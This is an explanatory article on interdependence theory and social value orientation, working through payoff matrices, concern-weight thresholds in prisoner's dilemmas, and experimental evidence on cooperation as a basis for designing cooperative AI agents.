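# Interdependence theory and social preferences as a model for cooperative AI

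## What interdependence theory says about games

Interdependence theory is a social psychology theory about how people affect one another's outcomes and what they do when their interests partly conflict. The American psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley published its first version in 1959. The theory's best-known idea concerns games in the game-theory sense, where each player's result depends on what the others choose. Kelley and Thibaut held that people act on how they value the payoffs after considering the other person, rather than on the payoffs the rules assign. AI researchers have since built this idea into artificial agents, hoping that agents with some concern for each other will cooperate where purely selfish ones fail.

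### Payoff tables and poor equilibria

A payoff table has one cell for every combination of choices, and each cell lists every player's payoff. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, quotes a standard example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two people sit in separate rooms, and each presses either a black button or a red one. In the table below, the first player's payoff comes first.

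| | Second player presses black | Second player presses red |
|---|---|---|
| **First player presses black** | +$1, +$1 | −$2, +$2 |
| **First player presses red** | +$2, −$2 | −$1, −$1 |

Pressing red pays a player more whatever the other does. If the other player presses black, pressing red wins $2 instead of $1. If the other player presses red, pressing red loses $1 instead of $2. Two players who reason this way each lose $1, although each would have won $1 if both had pressed black. The red-red outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. It is also a poor equilibrium, meaning one that leaves every player worse off than some other available outcome.

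A social dilemma is a situation in which the choices that benefit each individual leave the whole group worse off. The button game is also a mixed-motive game, because the players' interests partly agree (both prefer black-black to red-red) and partly conflict (each would most like to be the only one pressing red). Such conflicts are common outside the laboratory. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) gives the examples of choosing whether to do the dishes before a partner has to, prepare properly for a colleague's meeting, or avoid polluting.

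Much research has focused on the prisoner's dilemma, which is only one of many possible games. If only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 78 distinct games for two players with two choices each. Molho and Balliet report in *Navigating Interdependent Social Situations* that the game theorists Rapoport and Guyer classified 66 of these as asymmetric, eight as involving no conflict, and four, including the prisoner's dilemma, as symmetric games with conflict. Kelley and Thibaut wanted a description that would also cover the other games, including situations where one person holds most of the power.

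### How the theory developed

Thibaut and Kelley started from Kurt Lewin's field theory, which explained behaviour as a joint product of the person and the surroundings. According to Gaines (2016), in *Personality and Close Relationship Processes*, they extended this to pairs, so that what happens between two people depends on both of them and their situation. Their 1959 book, *The Social Psychology of Groups*, used payoff tables to describe such situations. In its opening lines, which Machia reprints in *Interdependence, Interaction, and Close Relationships*, they promise a structure that begins with "relatively simple assumptions" and adds others only when necessary.

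Thibaut and Kelley's original model assumed that people act out of self-interest, but experiments soon cast doubt on this. Experimenters running the prisoner's dilemma noticed that individuals leaned quite consistently towards either cooperation or selfishness. In 1968 the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock proposed that people have preferences about how outcomes are divided between themselves and others, and Van Lange and colleagues credit that line of work with leading Thibaut and Kelley to move away from their original model. In 1976 Huesmann and Levinger also criticized the 1959 theory for ignoring how social contact changes what people want.

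Kelley and Thibaut's second book, *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), was partly a response to that complaint, and it introduced the distinction between the payoffs a person is given and the payoffs a person acts on. Kelley later objected when people still classed the work as "exchange theory", the family of theories in which people trade rewards for rewards. Gaines is not entirely persuaded, because rewards and costs remain central to interdependence theory.

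*An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations*, which Kelley and five colleagues published in 2003, analyses 21 kinds of situation. The 1978 book had sorted situations along four dimensions: how much each person depends on the other, whether they depend on each other equally, in what way they depend on each other, and how far their interests correspond. The *Atlas* added how much the people know about each other's preferences and how the situation unfolds over time. Both additions matter for simulated worlds, where agents meet repeatedly and see only part of what is going on.

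### Three sources of control

The route by which people depend on each other has an exact meaning. Kelley and Thibaut split each player's payoffs into three parts:

- *Actor control* is the effect of a player's own choice on that player's payoff, averaged over what the other might do.
- *Partner control* is the effect of the other's choice on that payoff, averaged in the same way.
- *Joint control* is the effect of the two choices matching or failing to match, as when two friends care less about which film they see than about seeing it together.

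The 1978 book used the older names reflexive control, fate control and behaviour control.

In the button game, a player who switches from red to black gives up $1 on average and adds $3 to the other player's payoff. Joint control is zero. The two effects have opposite signs, so each player is tempted to press red. But because the $3 gain is larger than the $1 loss, both players end up better off if they both press black than if they both press red.

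Kelley and Thibaut also combined the three parts into an index of correspondence, which runs from +1 (the players want exactly the same things) to −1 (one player's gain is the other's loss). With A, P and J for actor, partner and joint control, and subscripts for the two players, the formula is

index = 2(A₁P₂ + P₁A₂ + J₁J₂) / (A₁² + P₂² + P₁² + A₂² + J₁² + J₂²)

The numerator compares the effect of each player's choice on that player with its effect on the other. In the button game, with black as the positive direction, A is −1 and P is +3 for both players, so the index is −0.6. The players' interests conflict a good deal, but not completely.

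The degree of correspondence also determines what people need to know about each other. Molho and Balliet point out that a partner's goodwill helps predict their behaviour when interests conflict. When interests coincide, the partner's competence is a better guide, because even a selfish partner will then try to do what is helpful.

### From the given matrix to the effective matrix

The given matrix is the table of payoffs that the rules or the environment assign. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) describe the preferences in it as "gut level" and self-centred. Borden gives an example adapted from a question that Kelley put to student couples. Two partners, Peter and Olga, share a flat that needs cleaning. Each rates how satisfying four possible events would be, and Peter's rating is listed first.

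| Given matrix | Olga cleans | Olga does other things |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter cleans** | +3, +5 | −6, +3 |
| **Peter does other things** | +8, +2 | −1, −5 |

Peter would rather not clean, whatever Olga does, but Olga wants a clean flat badly enough to clean it alone. In the game's one Nash equilibrium, therefore, she cleans and he does something else. The index of correspondence is only 0.16.

The next step is transformation, in which the players re-evaluate the given payoffs in light of others' outcomes, future consequences or norms. Peter realises that his help would please Olga and that he likes doing things with her, even chores. Olga finds that she likes the company too. Their new ratings form the effective matrix, the table of transformed payoffs that the players act on.

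| Effective matrix | Olga cleans | Olga does other things |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter cleans** | +8, +8 | −5, 0 |
| **Peter does other things** | +6, +1 | +1, −4 |

Olga still cleans regardless of what Peter does, but Peter now prefers to join her, so the only equilibrium is for both to clean. The index has risen to 0.61, mostly because of actor control. Peter now loses an average of 2 points when he cleans, down from 5, and Olga gains an average of 6.5 when she cleans, up from 4.5. Joint control, which was zero for Peter and slightly negative for Olga, is now positive for both. This change adds little to the index, but without it Peter would still leave the cleaning to Olga.

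In the original ratings, however, the change lowers Peter's score by five points and raises Olga's by three. The division is fairer, but the pair's total satisfaction falls slightly, from 10 to 8. Whether taking account of a partner raises the total depends on the game and on the kind of transformation.

Van Lange and colleagues name five transformations that depend only on outcomes, and pure self-interest is included as a sixth rule for comparison. The right-hand column shows the result of applying each rule to Peter's given matrix, assuming he expects Olga to clean.

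| Rule | What the player aims at | What Peter does |
|---|---|---|
| MaxOwn | The highest payoff for himself | Other things (8 against 3) |
| MaxOther | The highest payoff for the other | Cleans (5 against 2) |
| MaxJoint | The highest sum | Other things (10 against 8) |
| MinDiff | The smallest gap between the two | Cleans (a gap of 2 against 6) |
| MaxRel | The largest lead over the other | Other things (6 ahead against 2 behind) |
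| MinOther | The lowest payoff for the other | Other things (2 against 5) |

Peter leaves the vacuuming to Olga if he is selfish, spiteful or trying to maximize the couple's total payoff, and helps her if he is altruistic or egalitarian. A single choice is therefore weak evidence about the motive behind it.

In other transformations, players consider more than a single outcome. Kelley and Thibaut called one of these a sequential transformation, in which players compare policies over many rounds, such as taking turns at the cleaning, and judge each policy by its average result. In a transpositional transformation, one player moves first and announces the move, so the other faces a different choice from the one in the given matrix. Norms can also transform a choice, as when a couple settle a dispute by asking whose turn it is. These norms vary from place to place. *Are there cross cultural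 differences in the transformation of motivation process* (Chen, 2024) reports that the need to set aside one's first impulse when a partner behaves unpleasantly appears universal, while the resulting behaviour differs by culture.

These wider transformations need not involve any concern for the other person. Someone who cooperates today to secure cooperation tomorrow may be entirely selfish. In the theory, both this and cooperation out of concern for the other person count as transformations of motivation. The shared term is convenient for description, but it doesn't help determine whether concern for others produced a given act of cooperation.

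Researchers disagree about whether people really go through these steps. Kelley believed that the sequence from given to effective matrix reflects the actual structure of close relationships. Borden doubts it, because a long-standing partner usually approaches the dirty flat already knowing how the other feels, and may over the years have come to like activities that were once a concession. Van Lange and colleagues allow that a transformation may involve almost no thought. Molho and Balliet see a problem with the given matrix, because people outside the laboratory rarely know the true payoffs and have to infer them from experience and cues. It seems safest to read the effective matrix as a summary of how a person values the outcomes when choosing, without assuming that a selfish calculation came first.

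### Social value orientation and the slider measure

If people habitually favour one transformation over another, researchers should be able to measure that habit. Social value orientation (SVO) is the balance a person prefers between their own outcomes and those of others. It is one way to describe a social preference, which is a preference about what others receive as well as what one receives oneself.

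Researchers often express SVO as an angle on a plane, with the player's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's payoff on the vertical axis. A selfish person is at 0°, a person who gives both payoffs equal weight is at 45°, and a pure altruist is at 90°. Competitive people have negative angles. *Social Propensities* (2017) places MaxOwn, MaxJoint, MaxOther and MaxRel on this plane. The tangent of the angle is the concern weight, λ, which is how much a player values one unit of another's payoff relative to one unit of their own. It is 0 for the selfish person, 1 at 45°, and negative for the competitor. MinDiff has no fixed angle, because a person who dislikes gaps wants the other to gain when the other is behind and to lose when the other is ahead. This dislike is called inequity aversion, whether it concerns receiving less than others, more than others, or both.

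*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider measure, the most refined of the common instruments. A person sees six lines, each running between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and marks a preferred point on each line. The lines connect four points that represent an ideal altruist, prosocial, individualist and competitor. The right-hand column below shows the answers of an imaginary person who always picks the largest combined sum and splits evenly on item 5, where that sum never changes.

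| Item | One end (self / other) | Other end (self / other) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 85 |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| 3 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| 4 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 15 | 50 / 100 |
| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 75 / 75 |
| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |

The scorer averages the six amounts for self and the six for the other, subtracts 50 from each average to move the origin to the centre of the circle, and takes the angle:

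SVO = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

Here both averages are 80, the ratio is 30/30, and the angle is 45°. A consistently selfish person who is indifferent on item 1 and marks its middle averages 92.5 for self and 50 for the other, which gives an angle of 0°.

Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible scores only 61.39°, because the six lines cover part of the plane. A slider score of 61° and a programmed angle of 90° can therefore describe the same motive, which matters when researchers apply SVO to machines instead of people. The category boundaries also reflect this partial coverage. Murphy and colleagues classify scores above 57.15° as altruistic, from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive.

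In their first study, 56 people completed the slider and two older measures in sessions a week apart, and a lottery picked some of them to receive real money. About 59 per cent of the classifications were prosocial and about 35 per cent individualistic. Scores from the first and second use of the slider correlated at 0.915, compared with 0.599 for the older measure that also yields an angle. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent test on students with a longer interval, also found the slider the most reliable of the three, but showed that it sorts random answers into categories unevenly. One reason for caution is that a respondent who marked the middle of every line without reading the numbers would score 22.6°, just inside the prosocial range.

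The main score also does not distinguish generous people who want the largest sum from those who want equal shares, but nine optional items do. Among 79 consistently prosocial participants, 54 per cent were closer to equality and 45 per cent closer to the largest sum. The two motives often lead to the same choice, but they lead to different choices in Peter and Olga's flat.

### The claim about groups and the charge of circularity

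These ideas lead to the claim that groups can resist poor equilibria when their members combine self-interest with concern for others. Concern for others changes the effective matrix so that the mutually harmful outcome is no longer stable, while their remaining self-interest stops players from giving everything away to anyone who asks.

The claim has a descriptive form, that concern for others sustains human cooperation, and a design form, that engineers should build artificial agents with the same concern. The two forms need different evidence. Concern for others could be sound to program even if people cooperate mainly out of habit or fear for their reputation. It could also sustain human cooperation but fail in artificial agents, because they lack the norms and knowledge of one another that people have.

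The descriptive form faces an old charge of circularity. A psychologist can explain cooperation by saying that the person transformed the payoffs towards the joint outcome, and defection by saying that the transformation went the other way or never took place. Hodgson (2012) makes the general point in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*. The claim that people maximise their visible payoffs is testable and has turned out false, but the claim that they maximise their utility can't be refuted, because nobody can observe utility and a theorist can adjust it to fit any behaviour. The game theorist Ken Binmore, who prefers to explain cooperation by reciprocity and social norms, has called social preferences vacuous and circular on similar grounds. Abrams (2015), in *Accounting for Social Preferences*, replies that Binmore's objection depends on an ambiguity in how the theory is formulated.

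Kelley tried to observe the given and effective matrices separately by asking 96 students to rate events with two kinds of partner. Ratings with a partner who had no preferences were meant to estimate the given matrix, and ratings with a partner who had clear preferences were meant to estimate the effective matrix. Borden convincingly objects that these are two different given situations, not one situation before and after a transformation.

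A better reply is to measure the preference beforehand, in a separate task, and then predict the choice. The slider works for this because the stranger affected by each answer makes no decision. Respondents cannot be generous in the hope of a return, so their answers come closer to measuring concern alone than a move in a prisoner's dilemma would. In a second study, Murphy and colleagues had 100 new participants complete the slider and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma. Participants with higher angles were more likely to cooperate, though the correlation was modest (0.239). Unlike the circular version of the theory, this prediction could have failed, because the correlation could have been zero.

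Experimenters can also change a player's concern for the other player without changing the given matrix. Van Lange and colleagues describe an experiment by Batson and Ahmad in which participants learned, before choosing, that the other player had already defected, so cooperating could bring them nothing. Among participants who had read a message about the other player's recent break-up and tried to imagine how that person felt, 45 per cent still cooperated. Very few of those who had read the message with detachment, or had read no message, cooperated.

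Neither method works for every use of the idea. A score taken in advance captures only a lasting disposition, but Kelley also recognised transformations prompted by the situation, and researchers may still be explaining those after the fact. Wilson (2010), in *Social Preferences Aren't Preferences*, raises a deeper objection, that economists who speak of separate, private preferences inside the individual are forcing ordinary conduct to fit their models. A correlation between two tasks does not answer this objection, because it shows a regularity in behaviour without showing what causes it. The problem largely disappears with simulated agents, because the designer who writes another agent's payoff into the reward function knows the concern weight before the agent acts.

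## The prisoner's dilemma between players who care about each other

Designers who know the concern weight λ in advance can also calculate how it will change a game. For the prisoner's dilemma, a short calculation shows that two players who care moderately about each other may no longer face a prisoner's dilemma but still fail to cooperate.

### Two thresholds

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets R, the reward, when both cooperate and P, the punishment, when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker's" payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Suppose each player values an outcome at their own payoff plus λ times the other's.

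Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth R + λR and defecting is worth T + λS. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

λ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

Against a defector, cooperating is worth S + λT and defecting is worth P + λP, so cooperating is at least as good when

λ ≥ (P − S) / (T − P)

In both fractions, the numerator is what a player gives up by cooperating and the denominator is what the other player gains from it. Researchers often call T − R greed, because it is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S fear, because it is the loss from trusting a defector.

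In the button game from the previous section, greed and fear are both $1 and both thresholds are 1/3. Any player with λ above 1/3 presses black whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears once λ passes that value. The two thresholds are the same only because greed and fear are equal. When greed exceeds fear, it takes more concern to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector, and when fear exceeds greed, the reverse is true. If a player's λ lies between the two thresholds, their best choice depends on what the other player does, so they have to guess.

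The gap between greed and fear corresponds to joint control in Kelley and Thibaut's scheme. Joint control raises a player's payoff for matching the other player's choice when fear exceeds greed, and for not matching it when greed exceeds fear. Adding concern multiplies joint control by 1 + λ, so it can strengthen joint control but never reverse it.

### Chicken and the stag hunt

In Game A, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Greed is 2 and fear is 1. The threshold against a cooperator is 2/3, and the threshold against a defector is 1/4. If both players have λ = 1/2, the effective matrix is as follows.

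| Game A, λ = 1/2 | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because a player facing a defector now values cooperating at 2.5 and defecting at 1.5. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium either, because a player facing a cooperator values defecting at 5 and cooperating at 4.5. The game has become Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

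In two of its equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects. The cooperator's given payoff is 0 and the defector's is 5, so the pair earns more than the 2 points that two selfish players would get, but less than the 6 points from mutual cooperation. The cooperator gets less than a selfish player would have. In a third equilibrium, each player independently cooperates with probability 2/3, so both cooperate with probability 4/9 and both defect with probability 1/9.

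In Game B, T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Greed is now 1 and fear is 2, so the threshold against a cooperator is 1/3 and the threshold against a defector is 1. The same concern weight of 1/2 therefore produces a different game, in which each player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector.

| Game B, λ = 1/2 | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
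| **First player cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 4 |
| **First player defects** | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium and gives both players their favourite outcome. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player facing a defector prefers the 3 from defecting to the 2 from cooperating, but it is still worse for both than mutual cooperation. Two players who care about each other, and both know it, can keep defecting if each expects the other to defect.

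At λ = 1/2, a player in Game B should cooperate if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. In Game A, a player should cooperate only if that probability is below two-thirds. If it is higher, the player does better by defecting and exploiting the other's likely cooperation.

Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, count both Chicken and the stag hunt as social dilemmas, since defecting can be tempting in each and everyone loses if all defect. By that definition, moderate concern only replaces one social dilemma with another. The psychologist Robyn Dawes's older definition requires defection to give a higher payoff than cooperation whatever others do, so by that definition moderate concern removes the dilemma and leaves a coordination problem. Van Lange and colleagues also describe Pruitt and Kimmel's 1977 goal-expectation theory,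 which holds that people cooperate only if they want mutual cooperation and expect others to cooperate. In Game B, a λ of 1/2 makes players want mutual cooperation but doesn't make them expect it.

These intermediate cases are not rare. Game A is a game of Chicken for players with SVO angles from about 14° to 34°, and Game B is a stag hunt for those from about 18° to 45°. Most of the stag hunt range lies within the slider measure's prosocial category, so many of the people it classifies as prosocial would still have a reason to defect against a defector in Game B.

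Moving in turn can solve the problem in Game B. If one player moves first and announces the move, as in Kelley and Thibaut's transpositional transformation, a first mover with λ = 1/2 can safely cooperate, because the other player will prefer 4.5 to 4 and cooperate too. In Game A, the first mover does better by defecting and leaving the other to cooperate.

The two games also differ in how well they protect a caring player from a selfish one, who defects in both. In Game A, a player with λ = 1/2 still cooperates and gets 0, while the selfish player gets 5. In Game B, the same player defects, because cooperating would lower their own score by 2 points and raise the other player's by only 2. A caring player's remaining self-interest therefore stops them from giving everything away in Game B but not in Game A.

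### Other ways of caring

The rules Peter might have followed when deciding whether to clean the flat also turn Game A into other games. The table shows how a player following each rule values the four outcomes. For MinDiff, each value is the negative of the gap between the two players' payoffs.

| Rule | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Equilibrium if both follow the rule |
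|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxOwn | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Both defect |
| MaxJoint | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Both cooperate |
| MaxOther | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both cooperate |
| MinDiff | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| MaxRel | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Both defect |
| MinOther | −3 | −5 | 0 | −1 | Both defect |

MaxJoint is the same as λ = 1, which is above both thresholds. Players who follow MinDiff want only to match each other, so they have no reason to prefer 3 points each to 1 point each.

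Economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, the usual one for inequity aversion, avoids that odd result by combining a dislike of gaps with ordinary self-interest. It subtracts from a player's payoff a fraction of any lead over the other player (often called guilt) and a fraction of any shortfall (envy). In Game A, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 minus 5 times the guilt weight, so a player cooperates with a cooperator if the guilt weight is at least 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 minus 5 times the envy weight, which is always less than the 1 point from defecting. Enough guilt turns Game A into a stag hunt, whereas a λ of 1/2 turned it into Chicken, so a designer has to decide what kind of concern to give an agent as well as how much.

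### When players cannot see each other's concern

So far, each player has known how much the other cares. Strangers usually do not. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which players know only their own concern weight and form a belief about what the other will do. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, a player should cooperate when λ is at least

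[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

This cutoff is the expected loss from cooperating divided by the other player's expected gain. It equals one threshold when q = 1 and the other when q = 0. As the player becomes more optimistic, the cutoff rises from 1/4 to 2/3 in Game A and falls from 1 to 1/3 in Game B.

Hashidate then looks for beliefs that turn out to be correct when everyone acts on them. The main example has T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, which is Game B with 2 points taken off every payoff, which changes nobody's choice. Concern weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and everyone knows this. If everyone expects defection, the cutoff for cooperating is 1, which practically nobody reaches, so practically everyone defects. If everyone expects cooperation, the cutoff is 1/3 and everyone cooperates. The same population with the same payoffs can therefore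 end up in either outcome, depending on what people expect.

The bad outcome is unstable in this example. If people expected a tenth of the others to cooperate, a seventh would do so. If they then expected a seventh to cooperate, a fifth would, and cooperation would keep rising. This happens only if some people's λ is close to 1. If nobody's λ exceeded 0.6, nobody would cooperate unless they expected at least half of the others to, so a slight expectation of cooperation would die out.

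When greed exceeds fear and both players are in the same position, only one such belief is possible. Applying Hashidate's method to Game A, with concern weights (λ) spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, gives a cooperation rate of about 54 per cent. Players with λ above 0.44 cooperate, and the rest defect to take advantage of them.

Hashidate's analysis of players who do know each other's concern contains a mistake. According to Proposition 3.1, when fear exceeds greed, a player whose opponent has little or no altruism cooperates with certainty. This cannot be right if both players are selfish, since defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. The error arises because, at low levels of altruism, the formula for how often players cooperate when they choose at random gives a probability above 1. The proof replaces this with 1 without checking that cooperating is a best reply.

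The thresholds derived above are correct for two players with the same λ. When fear exceeds greed, both players defect below the lower threshold and cooperate above the higher one. Between the two thresholds, either outcome can be an equilibrium. The thresholds apply to a player's own concern, whereas in Proposition 3.1 a player's choice depends on the opponent's.

Hashidate's cutoff formula does not rely on the faulty proposition, so the result about self-fulfilling beliefs still holds. But the correction weakens the claim that private information is what turns cooperation into a coordination problem, because Game B is already a coordination problem when both players know that λ is 1/2.

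Hashidate also asks what happens when players doubt their own beliefs. A cautious player gives extra weight to the possibility that the other is selfish, and this weight grows as the player's confidence falls. In the worked example, T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. The player initially believes there is a 64 per cent chance that the other's λ is above 0.43, which Hashidate treats as favourable to cooperation. Hashidate measures confidence on a scale where higher numbers mean less doubt. The chance falls to 57 per cent when confidence is 20 and to 36 per cent when it is 5. When confidence is below about 10.3, the chance is less than even, and Hashidate concludes that cooperation collapses.

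That conclusion doesn't fit the example, where greed is larger than fear. By Hashidate's cutoff formula, a player in such a game who expects less cooperation needs less concern for the other player in order to cooperate, so doubt should make cooperation more likely. Hashidate gets the opposite result by using a shortcut and concedes that it leaves out the other player's response. The argument works for Game B, where a player with λ = 1/2 will cooperate if they see a 70 per cent chance of cooperation, but not if doubt lowers that estimate below two-thirds. Hashidate suggests testing the idea by comparing people with the same SVO and the same expectations to see whether the more confident ones cooperate more. The test would best suit games in which fear exceeds greed.

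### Greed and fear in experiments with people

The threshold against a cooperator is easier to test, because an experimenter can show the second player the first player's move, so the second player doesn't have to guess it. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had people play eight games of this kind with different payoffs. Second movers returned cooperation more often when they would gain less by defecting (T − R, the threshold's numerator) and when the first mover would lose more (R − S, its denominator). Few returned cooperation in all eight games, and most changed their approach from game to game. We would expect this if a person's λ were above the threshold in some games and below it in others, though people who sometimes choose at random could produce a similar pattern.

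The evidence from ordinary games with simultaneous moves is harder to interpret. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which T was 7, P was 2 and S was 1, while R varied between groups. The threshold against a defector was 0.2 in every group.

| R | Threshold against a cooperator | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 60% |

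Cooperation rose as the threshold fell. But *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that a higher R both reduces greed and increases what the pair gains by cooperating, so this experiment cannot show which of the two matters.

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants to try to separate the effects of fear, measured as (P − S)/P, from those of greed, measured as (T − R)/T. Fear best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while greed best explained those between games repeated a fixed number of times. Mengel concluded that policymakers would probably achieve more by making cooperation less risky than by making defection less tempting.

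Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people had played once or with changing partners, and found that the effect of fear depended heavily on which games they included. Two of the games were Chicken rather than prisoner's dilemmas, because S was higher than P. When the researchers kept only the 66 games with T > R > P > S, the estimated effect of fear fell from −0.255 to −0.142. When they also required mutual cooperation to produce the highest total, 36 games were left and the effect was −0.045, too small to distinguish from zero. With so few games, though, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

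They therefore ran their own experiments, using eight games that varied fear, greed and efficiency separately. Efficiency here means (R − P)/R, the share of the reward that a pair loses by defecting together. In the first main study, 162 students and 160 online workers signed up to play all eight games, with no results shown between games. In the second, 1,609 online workers played one game each.

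Greater efficiency increased cooperation in both studies. Among people who played a single game, raising efficiency from the low level to the high one increased cooperation by about 7 percentage points. Greed reduced cooperation in the first study but had no clear effect in the second, perhaps because people notice temptation more when they can compare several games. Fear had no significant effect in either study. These results are good evidence against Mengel's conclusion about one-shot games, at least where mutual cooperation gives the highest total.

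Concern for others could explain why efficiency matters most. Increasing R lowers only the threshold against a cooperator, and increasing P raises only the threshold against a defector. But changing T or S moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. Lowering S, for example, raises the threshold against a defector because cooperating with one leaves the player worse off, but lowers the threshold against a cooperator because defecting does them more harm. For a player of Game A who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, a one-point change in R or P moves the cutoff 2.5 times as far as a one-point change in T or S. Gächter and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including a belief that cooperating is simply right and a habit of thinking as a team, but they did not design their experiments to distinguish between them.

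Participants who expected more cooperation also cooperated more, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.48. Payoffs did not always determine these expectations. In the single-game study, most people seem to have expected the other player to choose whichever option was labeled A. The correlations may also arise because people who have decided to cooperate then assume that others will do the same.

Ng, Au and Lai (2024), in *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas*, dealt with this problem by controlling the expectation directly. In their third study, 210 students in Hong Kong learned the probability that a computer would cooperate on the other player's behalf. The students played one game in which greed was 6 and fear was 134, and another in which these values were swapped. As the thresholds predict, they cooperated more in the high-greed game when the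 probability was 30 per cent or less, and more in the high-fear game when it was 70 per cent or more.

They do not predict what happened within the high-greed game. There the cutoff rises from 0.03 to 1.40 as the other player becomes more likely to cooperate, so people with a fixed λ should have cooperated less. Instead they cooperated more, with the odds rising by about 2 per cent for each percentage point of expected cooperation, compared with 5 per cent in the high-fear game. A fixed λ also predicts that people with moderate concern will often cooperate with known defectors when fear is low. The registered plan for a related experiment, *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, leaves out replies to defection because earlier work had found cooperation after defection to be very rare.

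Inequity aversion fits this behaviour better, since a player who hates earning less than the other player never cooperates with a defector. Conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if others do or if one expects them to, also fits better. Neither model fits everyone, since nearly half of the empathetic participants in Batson and Ahmad's experiment cooperated with a known defector.

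## Public goods experiments and why people contribute

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups, and economists and psychologists have run it with many thousands of people. Most players give away money they could have kept. Researchers disagree about whether players give out of concern for others or because they misunderstand the game.

### The game and its usual course

In a widely used version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put into a group fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four players, including any who gave nothing. Each token in the fund therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player, which economists call the marginal per capita return (MPCR). The table shows what one player earns.

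| | Others give nothing | Others give 10 each | Others give 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player gives nothing** | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| **Player gives all 20** | 8 | 20 | 32 |

Giving all 20 tokens costs the player 12 in every column. The only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, which leaves everyone with 20 tokens when they could all have earned 32. Since the cost never changes, joint control is zero, and a player who wants the most money doesn't need to guess what the others will do. The same is true of a player with a fixed concern weight, who should give either everything or nothing.

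Real groups behave differently. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), Burton-Chellew and West collected results from 237 repeated games with 17,940 participants, excluding games in which players could talk to, punish or reward one another. On average, players gave 49 per cent of their tokens in the first round, and contributions fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, a group would still give about 27 per cent in the tenth round. An explanation needs to account for both the generous initial contributions and their slow decline.

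### The case for social preferences

If people contribute because they care about others, those with a higher SVO should contribute more. They do, but the link is modest. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. The correlation was 0.23 when participants played for money and 0.39 when they didn't.

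The lower figure is probably the better guide, because when no money is at stake, people who like to think of themselves as generous can act that way in both tasks at no cost. A correlation of 0.23 means that SVO accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in cooperation. The correlation is also close to the 0.239 that Murphy and colleagues found when they used the slider measure to predict choices in a prisoner's dilemma. Balliet and colleagues expected SVO to be more strongly linked to cooperation in one-shot games than in repeated ones, where even selfish players may have strategic reasons to cooperate, but they did not find this.

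In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) used interdependence theory to predict which traits should matter in which games, then combined 770 studies of six games. None of the 51 traits had an overall correlation with prosocial behaviour above 0.26, though a correlation of that size is not small by the standards of personality research. They also cite correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 when people play the same game again, and of about 0.40 between different games. People therefore seem to have lasting tendencies to cooperate or not, which personality measures only partly capture.

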